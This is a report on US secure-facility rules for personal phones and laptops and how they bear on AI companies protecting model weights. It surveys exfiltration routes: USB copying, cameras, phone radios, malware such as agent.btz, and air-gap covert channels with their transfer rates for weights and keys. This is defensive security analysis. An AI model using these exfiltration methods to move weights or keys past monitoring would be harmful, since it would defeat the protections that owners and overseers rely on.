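# Personal Phones and Laptops in Secure AI Facilities: What They May Not Process and When They May Connect

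## What the rules say and the terms they use

United States intelligence agencies do their most closely held work in secure rooms, and the rules for those rooms also cover the phones, laptops and watches that people own and carry. Agencies and their contractors build and run the rooms according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (version 1.5, 2020). Paragraph 10.B.1 of this manual contains two rules on what a personal device may do inside. The device may not process sensitive compartmented information. It may connect to an unclassified computer system in the room only if someone has physically disconnected its wireless capability and the official responsible for that system has approved.

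Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is classified intelligence that a person may see only if they hold a security clearance and an agency has admitted them to the particular compartment. A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that an agency has accredited for handling SCI. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive usually called ICD 705, confines all processing, storage, use and discussion of SCI to accredited SCIFs. The manual supplies the detail for this directive, including rules on wall construction, alarms and what people may carry inside.

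The manual calls phones, laptops and similar devices "portable electronic devices", or PEDs. Recent editions write PED/RCET, where RCET stands for recording capabilities and embedded technologies. The fullest definition is in the Director of National Intelligence's 2005 *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. It covers electronic devices that are easy to carry and may store, record or transmit text, images, video or sound. Its examples include laptops, cell phones and "watches with input capability", which would include any smartwatch. The 2020 manual's list of worrying technologies adds thumb drives and anything with a USB connection. A device is personally owned if it belongs to an individual rather than the government, a contractor or the employer, so 10.B.1 does not cover a company phone, even one its user always carries.

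An unclassified system is a computer or network that nobody has approved for classified information. SCIFs may contain such systems because people who work there still need ordinary telephones and email, and the manual has a chapter on unclassified telephones, computers, cameras and wireless networks. An unclassified system may have an outside connection, while a classified system a few feet away may sit behind an air gap, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Much of the worry about personal devices comes from that closeness, since a phone or laptop is a small computer with its own radios, storage and microphone.

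These rules mostly do not apply to AI companies. They are written for SCI, and ICD 705 applies to facilities that intelligence agencies accredit. An AI developer most wants to protect its model weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware. Encryption keys, training methods and unreleased code are almost as important. Most of this material is not classified, so 10.B.1 does not bind the people who work with it. 10.B.1 still matters to AI companies because proposed security standards for frontier AI borrow from the same body of rules, and because a developer that takes on SCI work will need rooms where the rules apply directly.

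### Bringing a device in, connecting it, processing data on it

Bringing a personal laptop into a SCIF raises three questions, and a yes to one does not answer the others.

Inside the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets an official admit a personal device to a SCIF if a comprehensive risk assessment finds it low-risk. A medium- or high-risk device first needs a mitigation, a measure such as removing a radio or microphone that brings the risk down to low. The official can also ban particular devices regardless of any mitigation the owner offers. The center's manual also makes approval depend on "a valid mission related requirement", so convenience is probably not enough. Outside the United States, the manual bans personal devices from SCIFs altogether. A device that its owner took abroad and left unattended may not enter a SCIF again.

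The second sentence of 10.B.1 governs connecting a personal device, and both of its conditions must be met. Airplane mode does not satisfy the requirement that the radio be "physically" disconnected, because it is a software setting. Approval from the right official does not remove that requirement. Disconnecting the radio does not by itself allow the laptop into the facility, because the laptop still has a camera, a microphone and storage. The permission covers only unclassified systems, and nothing in the chapter allows a personal device to connect to a classified one.

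The manual bans personal devices from processing SCI and lists no approval, mitigation or risk level that would lift the ban. A laptop may not be used to open an SCI document even if its radios have been removed, one official has allowed it into the room and another has allowed it onto the unclassified network. ICD 705 lets the head of an intelligence agency waive the security requirements for a given SCIF where there is a documented mission need, so the ban may not be absolute, though a government laptop would probably meet any such need.

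### Two officials with the same initials

The manual uses "AO" for two different officials. One is the accrediting official, who approves the room and decides which devices may enter it. The other is the authorizing official, who approves an information system and decides what may connect to it. Under ICD 705, the head of the agency has the power to accredit the room and may delegate it to a single named person.

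The opening chapters define AO as "Accrediting Official", but 10.B.1 requires approval from "the AO for the IS" (information system). The surrounding text fairly clearly shows that AO here means the authorizing official, so a reader who applies the first definition will take a connection request to the wrong person. Under 10.A.6, the AO collaborates, when appropriate, with the "authorizing official(s)" for information systems, which makes sense only if they hold different posts, and 10.C.1 draws the same distinction. The 2005 text supports this reading, because it required approval for a connection from the Designated Accrediting Authority, who was the official for systems despite the name. The Cognizant Security Authority (CSA) was responsible for rooms and entry.

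Version 1.5 made the confusion worse by replacing "CSA" with "AO" in Chapter 10 "where appropriate", according to its change history. In the previous edition, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications* (2017), the paragraph on connecting devices referred to the AO for the system, while the next paragraph, on devices abroad, left the decision to the CSA. Since 2020, both paragraphs have used "AO", but for different officials. ICD 705 bars the accrediting official from also serving as the official who grants waivers, but it does not bar one person from serving as both accrediting and authorizing official.

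### How the wording reached its present form

Before 2010 the rules for SCIFs came from Director of Central Intelligence Directive (DCID) 6/9, whose Annex D covered electronic equipment. In 2005 the newly created Office of the Director of National Intelligence replaced the first part of that annex through a policy memorandum, ICPM 2005-700-1, titled *Intelligence Community Update to Director of Central Intelligence (DCID) 6/9* (2005). The replacement text defines a PED. According to the memorandum, the change was needed because the technology had advanced and agencies needed standards for a program to let such devices in.

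It contains earlier forms of both of today's rules. Its ban on processing covered "classified intelligence information", which included SCI, intelligence from special access programs (a separate scheme of extra restrictions), and "collateral" intelligence, which is classified but belongs to no compartment. The current ban names only SCI, but that doesn't make it lawful to keep other classified information on a personal phone, since that information has its own rules.

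The rule on connecting was looser. A personal device needed only the Designated Accrediting Authority's approval to connect to an unclassified system. The 2005 text made physically disconnected wireless capability a condition only for connecting government- and contractor-owned devices to government systems. On paper, an employee's work laptop therefore faced a hardware condition that the employee's own laptop did not. The gap may have mattered less in practice, because every device still had to pass the risk test for entry, and the Director of National Intelligence put wireless devices in the most vulnerable class.

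In May 2010, ICD 705 rescinded DCID 6/9, its annexes and the 2005 memorandum, and the technical manual replaced them. By April 2012, the hardware condition also covered personal devices. It appears in version 1.2 of the manual, the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive's *Technical Specifications* (2012), and its wording has hardly changed since.

| Text | Processing on a personal device | Connecting one to an unclassified system |
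|---|---|---|
| Annex D, as replaced in 2005 | Banned for classified intelligence information | Approval of the official for the system |
| Version 1.2, April 2012 | Banned for SCI | Wireless physically disconnected, and approval of the official for the system |
| Version 1.4, September 2017 | As in 1.2 | As in 1.2, with "PED" now "PED/RCET" |
| Version 1.5, March 2020 | As in 1.4 | As in 1.4 |
| Version 1.5.1, July 2021 | As in 1.4 | As in 1.4 |

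So the condition arrived between 2005 and April 2012, probably late in that span but before version 1.2. Later editions list the changes in each version, and the entries for 1.2 include nothing on Chapter 10, which suggests that the sentence was already in an earlier edition of the manual. The list may be incomplete, however. Another policy memorandum amended DCID 6/9 in 2006 and could have introduced the condition first.

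Version 1.2 also included a sample table that agencies could use to sort devices into permitted and prohibited. Chapter 10 of version 1.4 no longer has it. The table barred all personally owned laptops from SCIFs, along with personal devices that could connect wirelessly to systems in the room. A footnote barred connecting cables and cradles as well. If an agency had adopted the table as printed, the permission in 10.B.1 would have applied to almost nothing. The table was only a sample, but it suggests that the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive expected the permission to be used rarely.

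The chapter also dropped its paragraphs on how government- and contractor-owned devices with disconnected wireless could connect to government systems, including classified ones. They were still there in 2012 but gone by 2020, most likely removed in the revision of Chapter 10 that the change history records for version 1.4. A condition that began in 2005 as a rule for official devices now appears in the chapter only as a rule for personal ones. For any portable device with wireless capability, official or personal, Chapter 10 now refers to a separate document from the Director of National Intelligence, *Wireless Technology in the Intelligence Community* (ES 2017-00043), so 10.B.1 does not contain all the rules for these devices.

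### Whether the text is still current

Version 1.5.1 of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications* (2021) repeats 10.B.1 word for word. Its only substantive change is a new chapter on officers from close foreign partners who work inside American SCIFs.

Accounts of what has happened since then differ. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describe a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 as the largest in fifteen years. They report new requirements for radio shielding and for TEMPEST protection, the government's name for controlling stray signals that reveal what equipment is processing. Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, describes a narrower change in *Modernizing the Secure Area*. Fisher writes that a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National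 Intelligence ordered every SCIF to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. That deadline would not require new text in ICD 705, but it would still have been hard on owners of older SCIFs, because the directive had let existing SCIFs keep to the requirements in force when an agency last accredited them.

The narrower account fits better with *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which says version 1.5.1 remains the governing baseline. It also reports that on May 4, 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for a formal compliance plan, which contractors had built around the 2028 date, and that a revised version of the standard is coming. Neither of the other accounts is wholly reliable on the details. The law firm's alert dates ICD 705 to 2008, two years before the Director signed it, and Fisher, writing in July 2026,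 still gives the 2028 deadline without mentioning the May memorandum. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an index of published directives, shows no successor to ICD 705, but it is a poor guide to the manual because the latest edition it lists is version 1.2.

None of these accounts mentions a change to the rules on personal devices. Paragraph 10.B.1 of version 1.5.1 is the text to work from until the revised standard appears.

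## How a personal device could carry data out of a secure room

A personal phone or laptop could take information out of a secure room in four ways. Someone could copy files onto it through a cable. Its camera or microphone could record what people in the room write or say, with or without the owner's knowledge. Its radio could send data over a network that the facility does not monitor. It could also pick up a covert channel, which is a signal that an infected computer sends by means not designed for communication, such as ultrasound or stray radio emissions. Separately, the device could bring in malware that infects a computer in the room and causes it to leak data later.

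These routes carry data at very different speeds. A fast cable can move an AI model's weights in minutes. Most of the covert channels that researchers have demonstrated would take years or centuries to move those weights, but several could move an encryption key in seconds.

### Cables, cameras and radios

A computer that accepts a phone over USB may let the user drag files onto the phone, which takes no special skill. The owner of a device may not think of its charging cable as a data connection. According to the U.S. Army's *Personal Electronic Devices*, an undated guide from Fort Detrick in Maryland, a smartwatch charges, uploads and downloads through the same USB cable. An employee who plugs in a watch to charge it has also opened a path for files, unless the port or the cable blocks data. Security staff can block or log USB storage on the computers they manage, but they have no control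 over the personal device, which its owner takes home.

The U.S. Army warns that a device's camera can photograph paper documents and computer screens. The camera needs no connection to do this, and the computer being photographed keeps no record of it. A microphone can record or transmit conversations without the phone owner's knowledge. Spyware, software that gives an outsider control of a device, can turn on the microphone and camera of a phone, tablet or laptop, even one that belongs to a loyal employee. According to the Army guide, foreign intelligence services spent sixty years trying to sneak listening devices, transmitters and cameras into classified workspaces. The guide's next line reads only "Today…", presumably meaning that employees now carry in all three in a single device they bought themselves.

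For an AI developer, cameras and microphones mainly threaten information that is short or discussed aloud. A full screen of text holds perhaps 4,000 characters, enough for a password or the settings of a training run. A few dozen photographs could cover an important piece of unreleased code. Stealing model weights this way is impractical, since a terabyte would take about 250 million photographs even if every character carried a full byte.

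A device's own radio can carry data out without crossing the network that the facility monitors. Security staff can log connections on their own network and stop a suspicious transfer, but they can't inspect a phone's cellular connection, which goes straight to a commercial tower. Attackers can also use that connection to get in. The U.S. Army describes always-online devices as a means for adversaries to hack into its networks "24/7 without warning". If a phone shares its connection with a computer over a cable or Wi-Fi, the computer gains a second route to the internet that bypasses any firewall protecting the first. This is one good reason for the hardware condition in 10.B.1.

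The Army guide cites military guidance that a Fitbit poses minimal risk if its Bluetooth and USB interfaces are disabled, since it then has no way to send data. A phone poses more risk because, even with its radio disabled, it can store data it records in the room until someone restores the connection or copies the files off. Walls that block radio have the same weakness, because the phone can send the stored data once its owner takes it outside.

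### Malware carried in: agent.btz

An air gap does not stop an employee from plugging in a device. The standard example is agent.btz, a worm that got into US military networks in 2008. *GAIROSCOPE* (Guri, 2022) reports that someone inserted an infected USB flash drive into a laptop attached to United States Central Command, and the malware infected networks at a US base in the Middle East. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) adds that the worm was designed to spread through removable media and reportedly affected classified Department of Defense networks.

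Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and the first relies on Wikipedia. They support the limited conclusion that a small portable device carried malware into networks that were supposed to be well separated from the outside. Neither covers who owned the drive or whether the attackers got any data back out. The case is still relevant to phones and laptops because a phone connected by USB can appear to a computer as storage, like a flash drive. Unlike a flash drive, a phone is also online most of the day and can pick up new malware there.

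Other malware besides agent.btz has targeted highly secured and isolated networks. Guri counts more than 25 reported pieces. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, crossed air gaps by several methods, including infected USB drives, and attacked the kind of industrial control systems that nuclear facilities use. In August 2023, the security company Kaspersky found malware that used infected USB drives to reach isolated networks, and attributed it to the espionage group APT31.

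ProjectSauron, which came to light in 2016, is the most instructive of these cases for data theft. According to Guri, it took data off an isolated network with an infected USB device, kept the data in hidden partitions and went unnoticed for five years. The attackers used an object that people were already carrying in and out, and did not need ultrasound or stray radio signals.

### Covert channels from an isolated computer

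Malware on an isolated computer can send data out through a covert channel even if no flash drive leaves the room. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for neurotechnology, distinguishes covert channels, in which a compromised device deliberately encodes information in some physical effect, from side channels, which leak information from a device that nobody has compromised.

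The covert-channel experiments all follow roughly the same sequence. Malware on the computer converts the secret into ones and zeros. It then makes some component, often a speaker, a cable or the memory, behave slightly differently for a one than for a zero. A nearby receiver records the difference and reconstructs the bits. If the receiver is a phone, it can send the reconstructed data over the internet.

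This research first involved phones in 2014, when Guri, Kedma and colleagues made a computer's video cable emit FM radio signals and received them with a Samsung Galaxy S3's built-in FM radio (*AirHopper*). Both the computer and the phone had to run the researchers' malware. Sending a 100-byte password file took eight to ten seconds. Half a megabyte took 11 to 15 hours, which the researchers considered impractically slow. Many current phones have no usable FM radio, so this particular attack is mostly of historical interest.

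A year later, some of the same researchers used a computer's memory to generate signals at cellular frequencies, which every mobile phone has to receive (Guri, Kachlon and colleagues, 2015, *GSMem*). An ordinary phone could pick up the signals from up to 5.5 meters away, and a dedicated receiver from more than 30. But to receive them on a phone, the researchers had to hide malware in its baseband firmware, the low-level software that runs the cellular radio. This firmware is much harder to tamper with than an ordinary app.

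GAIROSCOPE made it easier for the phone to receive data. Earlier acoustic attacks needed the phone's microphone, and phone operating systems tightly restrict access to it. Guri instead used the gyroscope, the sensor that detects how the phone is turning. Ultrasonic tones from the computer's loudspeaker cause tiny vibrations in this sensor, which an app can read with few permissions and no warning icon. A web page can also read the sensor in some Android browsers, so an attacker might not need to install anything on the phone.

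In an open room, the three phones that Guri tested mostly lost the signal within about two meters, and the top speed of eight bits per second worked only within a meter. A narrow room extended the range to eight meters for the better phones. The sensor used probably matters more to a security officer than the range, because removing a phone's microphone does not close this channel. Removing the loudspeakers from the isolated computer would close it.

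*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) showed that a smartwatch's microphone can pick up data sent as ultrasound by an infected computer, at distances of more than six meters and at up to 50 bits per second. The watch had to be infected too, and the signal depended on which way the wrist was facing and whether the wearer's body was in the way. At 50 bits per second, with a laptop's built-in speaker, one bit in eight was wrong at six meters and the signal was lost at eight. At five bits per second, the same laptop's signal arrived without errors at up to nine meters. Typing did not interfere, because keyboard noise is mostly at much lower frequencies.

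The slowest of the recent channels uses a phone plugged into an isolated computer only to charge. In *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), malware on the computer changed the power or device state of the USB connection so that the phone alternated between charging and not charging. An ordinary app read the bits from the battery status on Android phones, while on iPhones the researchers watched the charging indicator. Because the stolen data never travels as USB data, a tool that inspects file transfers over USB would not detect it.

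This attack needs administrator rights on the computer, failed with some combinations of equipment, and may cause visible notifications. Choi and colleagues recommend that defenders monitor changes in USB power as security events. Even with these limits, charging is a weaker reason to connect a device to a computer than it seems, particularly when there is a wall socket nearby.

Metal shielding helps against radio signals, but some channels use other effects, such as magnetic fields. *SPECTER*'s comparison of earlier work includes MAGNETO, in which a phone's magnetometer, the sensor behind its compass, picks up data from the magnetic field of a computer's processor at up to five bits per second. *Threat Vectors* lists a magnetic method that works even through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. Ben-Gurion University's research page *Dr. Mordechai Guri* describes another low-frequency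 technique, in which a phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna receives up to 1,000 bits per second. A visitor could carry such a receiver, and the malware that sends the data from the computer needs no special privileges.

#### Faster channels with dedicated receivers

Other experiments, which use equipment few people carry, are less relevant to a rule about phones but show how fast a covert channel can be. In RAMBO, Guri generated radio signals from a computer's memory and received them with a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that decodes signals in software. The channel carried 1,000 bits per second at three meters, with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong, and 100 bits per second at seven meters with no errors.

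*TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) used ordinary commercial LoRa equipment to receive a signal from a video cable. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio system that companies use for sensors and meters. The equipment could decode the signal at up to 87.5 meters or at up to 21,600 bits per second. Because such receivers are already common, an attacker may not have to plant a special one near the target.

In *TrojPix* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used malware to make changes to a monitor's picture that are too small to see but alter the radio emissions of the video cable. None of the 50 volunteers who looked at the screen noticed a difference. With a software-defined radio and a directional antenna 20 meters away, the researchers received data at a peak of 8.1 million bits per second, about 27 times the rate of the fastest earlier channel in their comparison. At ten meters, they transferred a 10-megabyte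 file in 41.6 seconds. A concrete wall 30 centimeters thick made little difference to accuracy. At 208 meters, they recovered one complete packet, which proves that the signal reaches that far but gives little indication of how useful it would be there.

| Experiment | Signal | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | What the attacker must first compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper, 2014 | FM radio from a video cable | Phone's FM radio | 1–7 m | 104–480 | Computer and phone |
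| GSMem, 2015 | Cellular-band radio from memory | Ordinary phone, or a dedicated receiver | 1–5.5 m with the phone, over 30 m with the receiver | 1,000 in the TrojPix comparison, probably with the dedicated receiver | Computer, and the phone's baseband firmware if a phone receives |
| GAIROSCOPE, 2022 | Ultrasound from a loudspeaker | Phone's gyroscope | Up to 6 m, or 8 m in a narrow room | 1–8 | Computer, plus an app or web page on the phone |
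| RAMBO, 2024 | Radio from memory | Software-defined radio | 3 m or 7 m | 1,000 at 3 m, 100 at 7 m | Computer |
| SmartAttack, 2025 | Ultrasound from a loudspeaker | Smartwatch microphone | Over 6 m | Up to 50, most reliable at 5 | Computer and watch |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025 | Radio from a video cable | Commercial LoRa equipment | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21,600 | Computer |
| TrojPix, 2026 | Radio from a video cable | Software-defined radio with directional antenna | 20 m at peak speed, one packet at 208 m | Up to 8.1 million | Computer, without administrator rights |
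| SPECTER, 2026 | Changes in USB charging | Phone on a charging cable | Length of the cable | 0.2–0.25 | Computer, with administrator rights, plus an Android app or a view of the charging indicator |

The longest distance and the highest rate in the same row often come from separate tests, so a row does not necessarily describe a single result. The researchers also controlled both ends of each link, which a real attacker would not. Still, the effect does not depend on one laboratory's methods. Guri and his colleagues in Israel did most of the work with phones, but separate teams in South Korea and China ran the two 2026 experiments.

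How far away people leave their phones also matters. Guri recommends keeping smartphones at least eight meters from the secured area to defend against GAIROSCOPE. Sound mostly stays in the room, but in the AirHopper experiments, phones in adjacent rooms could receive radio signals from long, unshielded projector cables. A phone on a shelf just outside the door may therefore still be in range of a radio channel, though out of range of most others.

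### How long a theft would take

The time a theft takes is the number of bits to move divided by the transfer rate. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, about the size of a model with 500 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. At 50 bits per second, the top speed of SmartAttack, moving a terabyte takes 160 billion seconds, or about 5,000 years. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second cable, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

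An encryption key is much smaller, commonly 256 bits, and takes about five seconds to send at 50 bits per second. Even the charging-cable attack could send one in 17 to 21 minutes, and many people leave a phone plugged in for longer than that.

| Path | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a charging cable (SPECTER) | 0.25 | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Smartwatch, most reliable speed (SmartAttack) | 5 | 51 seconds | 50,000 years |
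| Smartwatch, top speed | 50 | 5 seconds | 5,000 years |
| Memory to software-defined radio (RAMBO) | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| Video cable to LoRa equipment (TEMPEST-LoRa) | 21,600 | Under 0.1 seconds | 12 years |
| Video cable to software-defined radio (TrojPix) | 8.1 million | Under 0.1 seconds | 11 days |
| Phone's own mobile connection, assuming a 50-megabit upload | 50 million | Under 0.1 seconds | 2 days |
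| Slower USB cable | 480 million | Under 0.1 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| 10-gigabit cable | 10 billion | Under 0.1 seconds | 13 minutes |

These figures are best cases, with no errors, pauses or repeated transmissions. The cable figures also assume that the device has a terabyte free and can write to its storage as fast as the cable delivers. Many phones don't meet these conditions, and many have the slower kind of USB port. Copying then takes hours instead of minutes, which may give someone a chance to notice. Cables and storage are still the threat to weights, while slow covert channels threaten keys, passwords and other short secrets.

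The two threats can combine. A company may keep encrypted copies of its weights in backups or on rented servers, with weaker protection than the originals, because the encryption is supposed to make them safe. An attacker who has already copied one of those files needs only the key to read it, so stealing a 256-bit key can be as damaging as stealing the whole terabyte of weights. The bottom rows of the table therefore don't show that a smartwatch is harmless to an AI company.

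TrojPix makes the division less clear. The fastest earlier channel in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues ran at 300,000 bits per second over three meters, so a terabyte would have taken about ten months. At TrojPix's peak speed, it would take 11 days. Their transfer of a 10-megabyte file ran at about 2 million bits per second, and at that speed a terabyte would take about 46 days, which a patient intelligence service might well accept.

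A real theft of this kind would probably take longer, because the malware pauses whenever someone uses the computer. The largest file in the experiment was 10 megabytes, so nobody has shown that the channel runs reliably for weeks. The malware also needs a machine that has both a monitor cable and access to the weights, and servers that hold weights often have no monitor. More importantly for the rules on personal devices, confiscating every phone in the building would not have prevented reception, because the receiver was laboratory radio equipment that could stand on the far side of a wall.

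Shielding and limits on how fast data can leave the protected system are better defenses against that kind of attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the US think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo suggests such limits for interfaces that give access to model weights. Security Level 5 is a proposed level of AI security meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo also suggests air-gapped access for the most flexible work on highly sensitive material. Adopting this would make covert channels more relevant to AI companies than they are now.

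### The objection that the computer is already infected

All the covert channels in the first table start with malware on the isolated computer. Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should worry about a watch when the attack works only after a much bigger failure. Tom's Hardware's *University researchers tout using smartwatches to steal data from air-gapped systems* called SmartAttack theoretical and hard to pull off. Choi and colleagues state that the initial infection and the administrator rights are outside the scope of their paper. Several of the attacks also require the phone or watch to be infected and near the right computer at the right time.

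The malware Agent.btz, Stuxnet and ProjectSauron all infected networks that their owners had tried to isolate. An air gap makes infection harder, but there is a fairly long record of such infections, so a facility takes a risk if its whole plan depends on its computers staying clean.

Getting in is also a separate problem from getting data out. Malware may arrive in a hardware component, a software update or a drive that someone uses once, and none of these necessarily provides a way to send data back. Stuxnet could do its damage without one because its purpose was sabotage, but stealing data requires one. Guri began his research because, as he recalls in an article on Ben-Gurion University's website, everyone was discussing how to break in while "no one was talking about getting the information out."

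Security engineers build defenses in layers because any one of them may fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a one in ten chance of infecting an isolated computer, and that a ban on personal devices fails one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, an attack that needs both succeeds one time in a hundred. Dropping the ban because the computer is supposed to be clean makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed. Real failures are often not independent, since one dishonest employee could bring in both the infected drive and the phone. In that case the ban reduces the risk by less than a factor of ten, but it usually still reduces it.

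Some attacks need no malware. In *Improved Video Eavesdropping using Pixel Clock Tracking and Complex-Domain Averaging*, O'Connell and Kuhn describe a side channel they demonstrated at the University of Cambridge. They captured unintended emissions from the video cable of an isolated Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and turned them into live video approximating what was on its screen. Their equipment was inexpensive and off the shelf, but it was a software-defined radio, not a phone, so the demonstration supports shielding cables more than banning phones.

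The objection somewhat weakens the case for basing strict device rules on covert-channel research. In the real incidents that Guri describes, malware moved on USB drives, and none involved a phone receiving ultrasound or stray radio. If covert channels were the only danger, a company with no loudspeakers on its isolated computers and good control over its USB ports might decide that the remaining risk from phones was small.

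Personal devices can also carry data out without any malware on the secure computer. A person can photograph a screen, or a phone can record a meeting. Copying files over a cable may require only a user who has access to them. Because of these ordinary routes, the case for keeping personal devices out would be nearly as strong without Guri's research.

### Why it matters who owns the device

An employer's phone has the same camera, microphone and radio as an employee's own phone, and spyware works equally well on both. Ownership matters because it determines what the facility can know and do about the device.

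An employer can choose which apps go on its own phones, schedule updates and reject phones that fall behind. The owner of a personal phone makes those decisions alone, and may let a child install games on it. Guri and colleagues argued in 2014 that attackers have far more ways into a mobile phone than into an isolated computer, because phones connect to the outside through cellular networks, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cables. In an attack that requires infecting both devices, a personal phone is therefore probably the easier target. Guri and colleagues expected an attacker to use social networks and phishing to find employees who work near the target computer, then infect their phones.

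Repairs are harder to track than apps. After a shop replaces a cracked screen, neither the owner nor the employer knows for certain whether it changed anything else inside the phone. Repairs also weaken any mitigation that depends on removing hardware. A security officer may watch a technician remove the microphone from a personal phone, but cannot stop the owner from having a new one fitted later. Most owners would have an innocent reason, such as wanting to make calls normally again.

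Travel raises a similar difficulty, because the rule that a device left unattended abroad may not enter a SCIF again depends largely on the owner noticing the lapse and reporting it. An employer can lend staff a separate phone for a trip and wipe or destroy it afterward, but it can't easily do that with a personal phone that contains family photographs. The attack routes that Nevo reproduces from an earlier RAND report on securing model weights include physical access to devices in other locations and malicious placement of portable devices. Both could apply to a phone left in a hotel room, if someone tampers with it there and its owner unknowingly carries it into the secure room.

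The biggest difference between a personal phone and one the facility owns may be how freely the facility can inspect it. A facility can examine its own phone at any time, keep it for a month and take it apart. A personal phone holds private messages, medical information and bank details, and its owner can object to a search. The employer may have no legal right to insist. An employee can agree to inspections in advance, but consent covers only what the agreement describes, and a thorough forensic examination is a lot to ask of someone who wants to bring in a watch. The facility may therefore be unable to confirm that a personal device is clean, even when it is.

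An employer's device can also be unsafe. The laptop in the agent.btz case was attached to a military command and was presumably official equipment. A careful person's up-to-date phone may well be more secure than a company phone that nobody has updated for two years. Owning a device lets the facility manage and inspect it, and a company that never does either gains very little from owning its phones.

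## Deciding which rules apply to an AI facility and its data

A security officer at an AI company needs to know which rules cover a room before making decisions about personal phones there. The rules could come from the classification system, a government contract, a standard the company has chosen to adopt, or the company's own policy. It makes sense to check these sources in that order, because each can override the ones after it. When several cover the same room, company policy can add restrictions but cannot remove any.

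### From classified data down to company policy

SCI has to stay in a SCIF, where the federal rules settle most questions. Suppose an intelligence agency buys a model and the developer sends two engineers to install it in the agency's SCIF. The agency's rules cover the engineers' phones even if they work only on unclassified installation notes, because the entry rules apply to the room. Their work laptops belong to the developer, so 10.B.1 does not cover them, but the agency still decides whether the laptops can be brought in. For classified information that is not SCI, the officer should get the handling rules from the agency that owns the information.

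A model fine-tuned on classified documents is a harder case. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that it can be difficult to prove that a model has not memorized sensitive data. A cautious officer would treat the new weights as classified at the same level as the documents until the agency decides otherwise, even though the original weights remain unclassified.

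If nothing is classified, the officer should read the company's government contracts, including any clauses passed down by a prime contractor, because government work does not imply any particular device rule. Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model on maintenance records that the Department of Defense treats as controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive but unclassified government data. NIST SP 800-171 contains the security requirements for contractors who hold such data, and one of them is to control which mobile devices connect to their systems. An engineer who wants the project's email on a personal phone would then need approval under the contract, even if the IT department saw no need for it. The requirement covers the systems that handle the records, so it does not apply to the developer's other clusters.

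A company with no such contract may still have adopted a standard voluntarily. For example, the developer might decide that its next model needs SL5 protection and fit out a research office to match, though no law requires it. Employees must then follow the standard's device rules as a condition of working there, but the company can drop those rules later unless it has promised a customer or a government to keep them. More general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, are less help, because a company could probably hold either certificate and still let people carry phones past the servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* surveys these and other widely used standards for places where their assumptions fail when applied to AI.

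The last case is a commercial training cluster that holds unclassified weights, with no government contract and no adopted standard. The company can allow phones, subject to the building operator's rules. The officer may copy 10.B.1 but cannot cite it as a legal requirement.

### How the SL5 standard adapts SCIF rules

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to copy SCIF rules for AI. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together security staff from AI developers, government and data center companies, published the first draft in March 2026. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, so it fills in and adds to existing controls without replacing them. It is meant to defend against attackers with resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget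 of up to $1 billion.

The draft takes an "applicable subset" of the ICD 705 requirements and changes some of the terms. It replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information", which covers models above a certain capability and associated secrets. The government decides what is classified, but each company sets its own capability threshold, so two companies with equally capable models could reach different answers about what needs protection.

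The company also approves its own rooms, with its chief security officer or site security manager taking the place of the agency's accrediting official. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Their doubt seems justified, because an officer who refuses a senior researcher's request to keep a phone may have to defend the refusal to the same executives who want the research finished. An outside auditor could reduce that pressure, but the draft does not require one for accreditation.

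The draft divides space into Red Zones, where SL5-protected information may be processed or stored, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. One building may contain both. All equipment on the air-gapped SL5 network must be in a Red Zone. The systems with direct access to the most capable models sit in more isolated parts of that network, called Weight Enclaves. Because the network can extend to remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, a Red Zone may be an ordinary-looking room full of researchers. The phone rule would therefore affect many more people than the technicians who maintain the servers.

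#### No control names personally owned devices

Control SC-15(3) keeps phones out of Red Zones by barring wireless devices, cameras and microphones, whoever owns them. No control in the draft names personally owned devices. The closest mention is in NIST's commentary on the control for identifying devices, under which an organization may include devices it does not own, but Thiergart and colleagues apply that control only to AI chips inside Weight Enclaves.

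This hardly matters for phones and smartwatches, since nearly all of them have a radio and a microphone. But USB sticks and some old music players have neither, so SC-15(3) does not clearly exclude them, although they are well suited to copying files. The control also requires wireless capabilities to be "physically removed or disabled", which could be read as allowing a software setting. 10.B.1 does not allow one.

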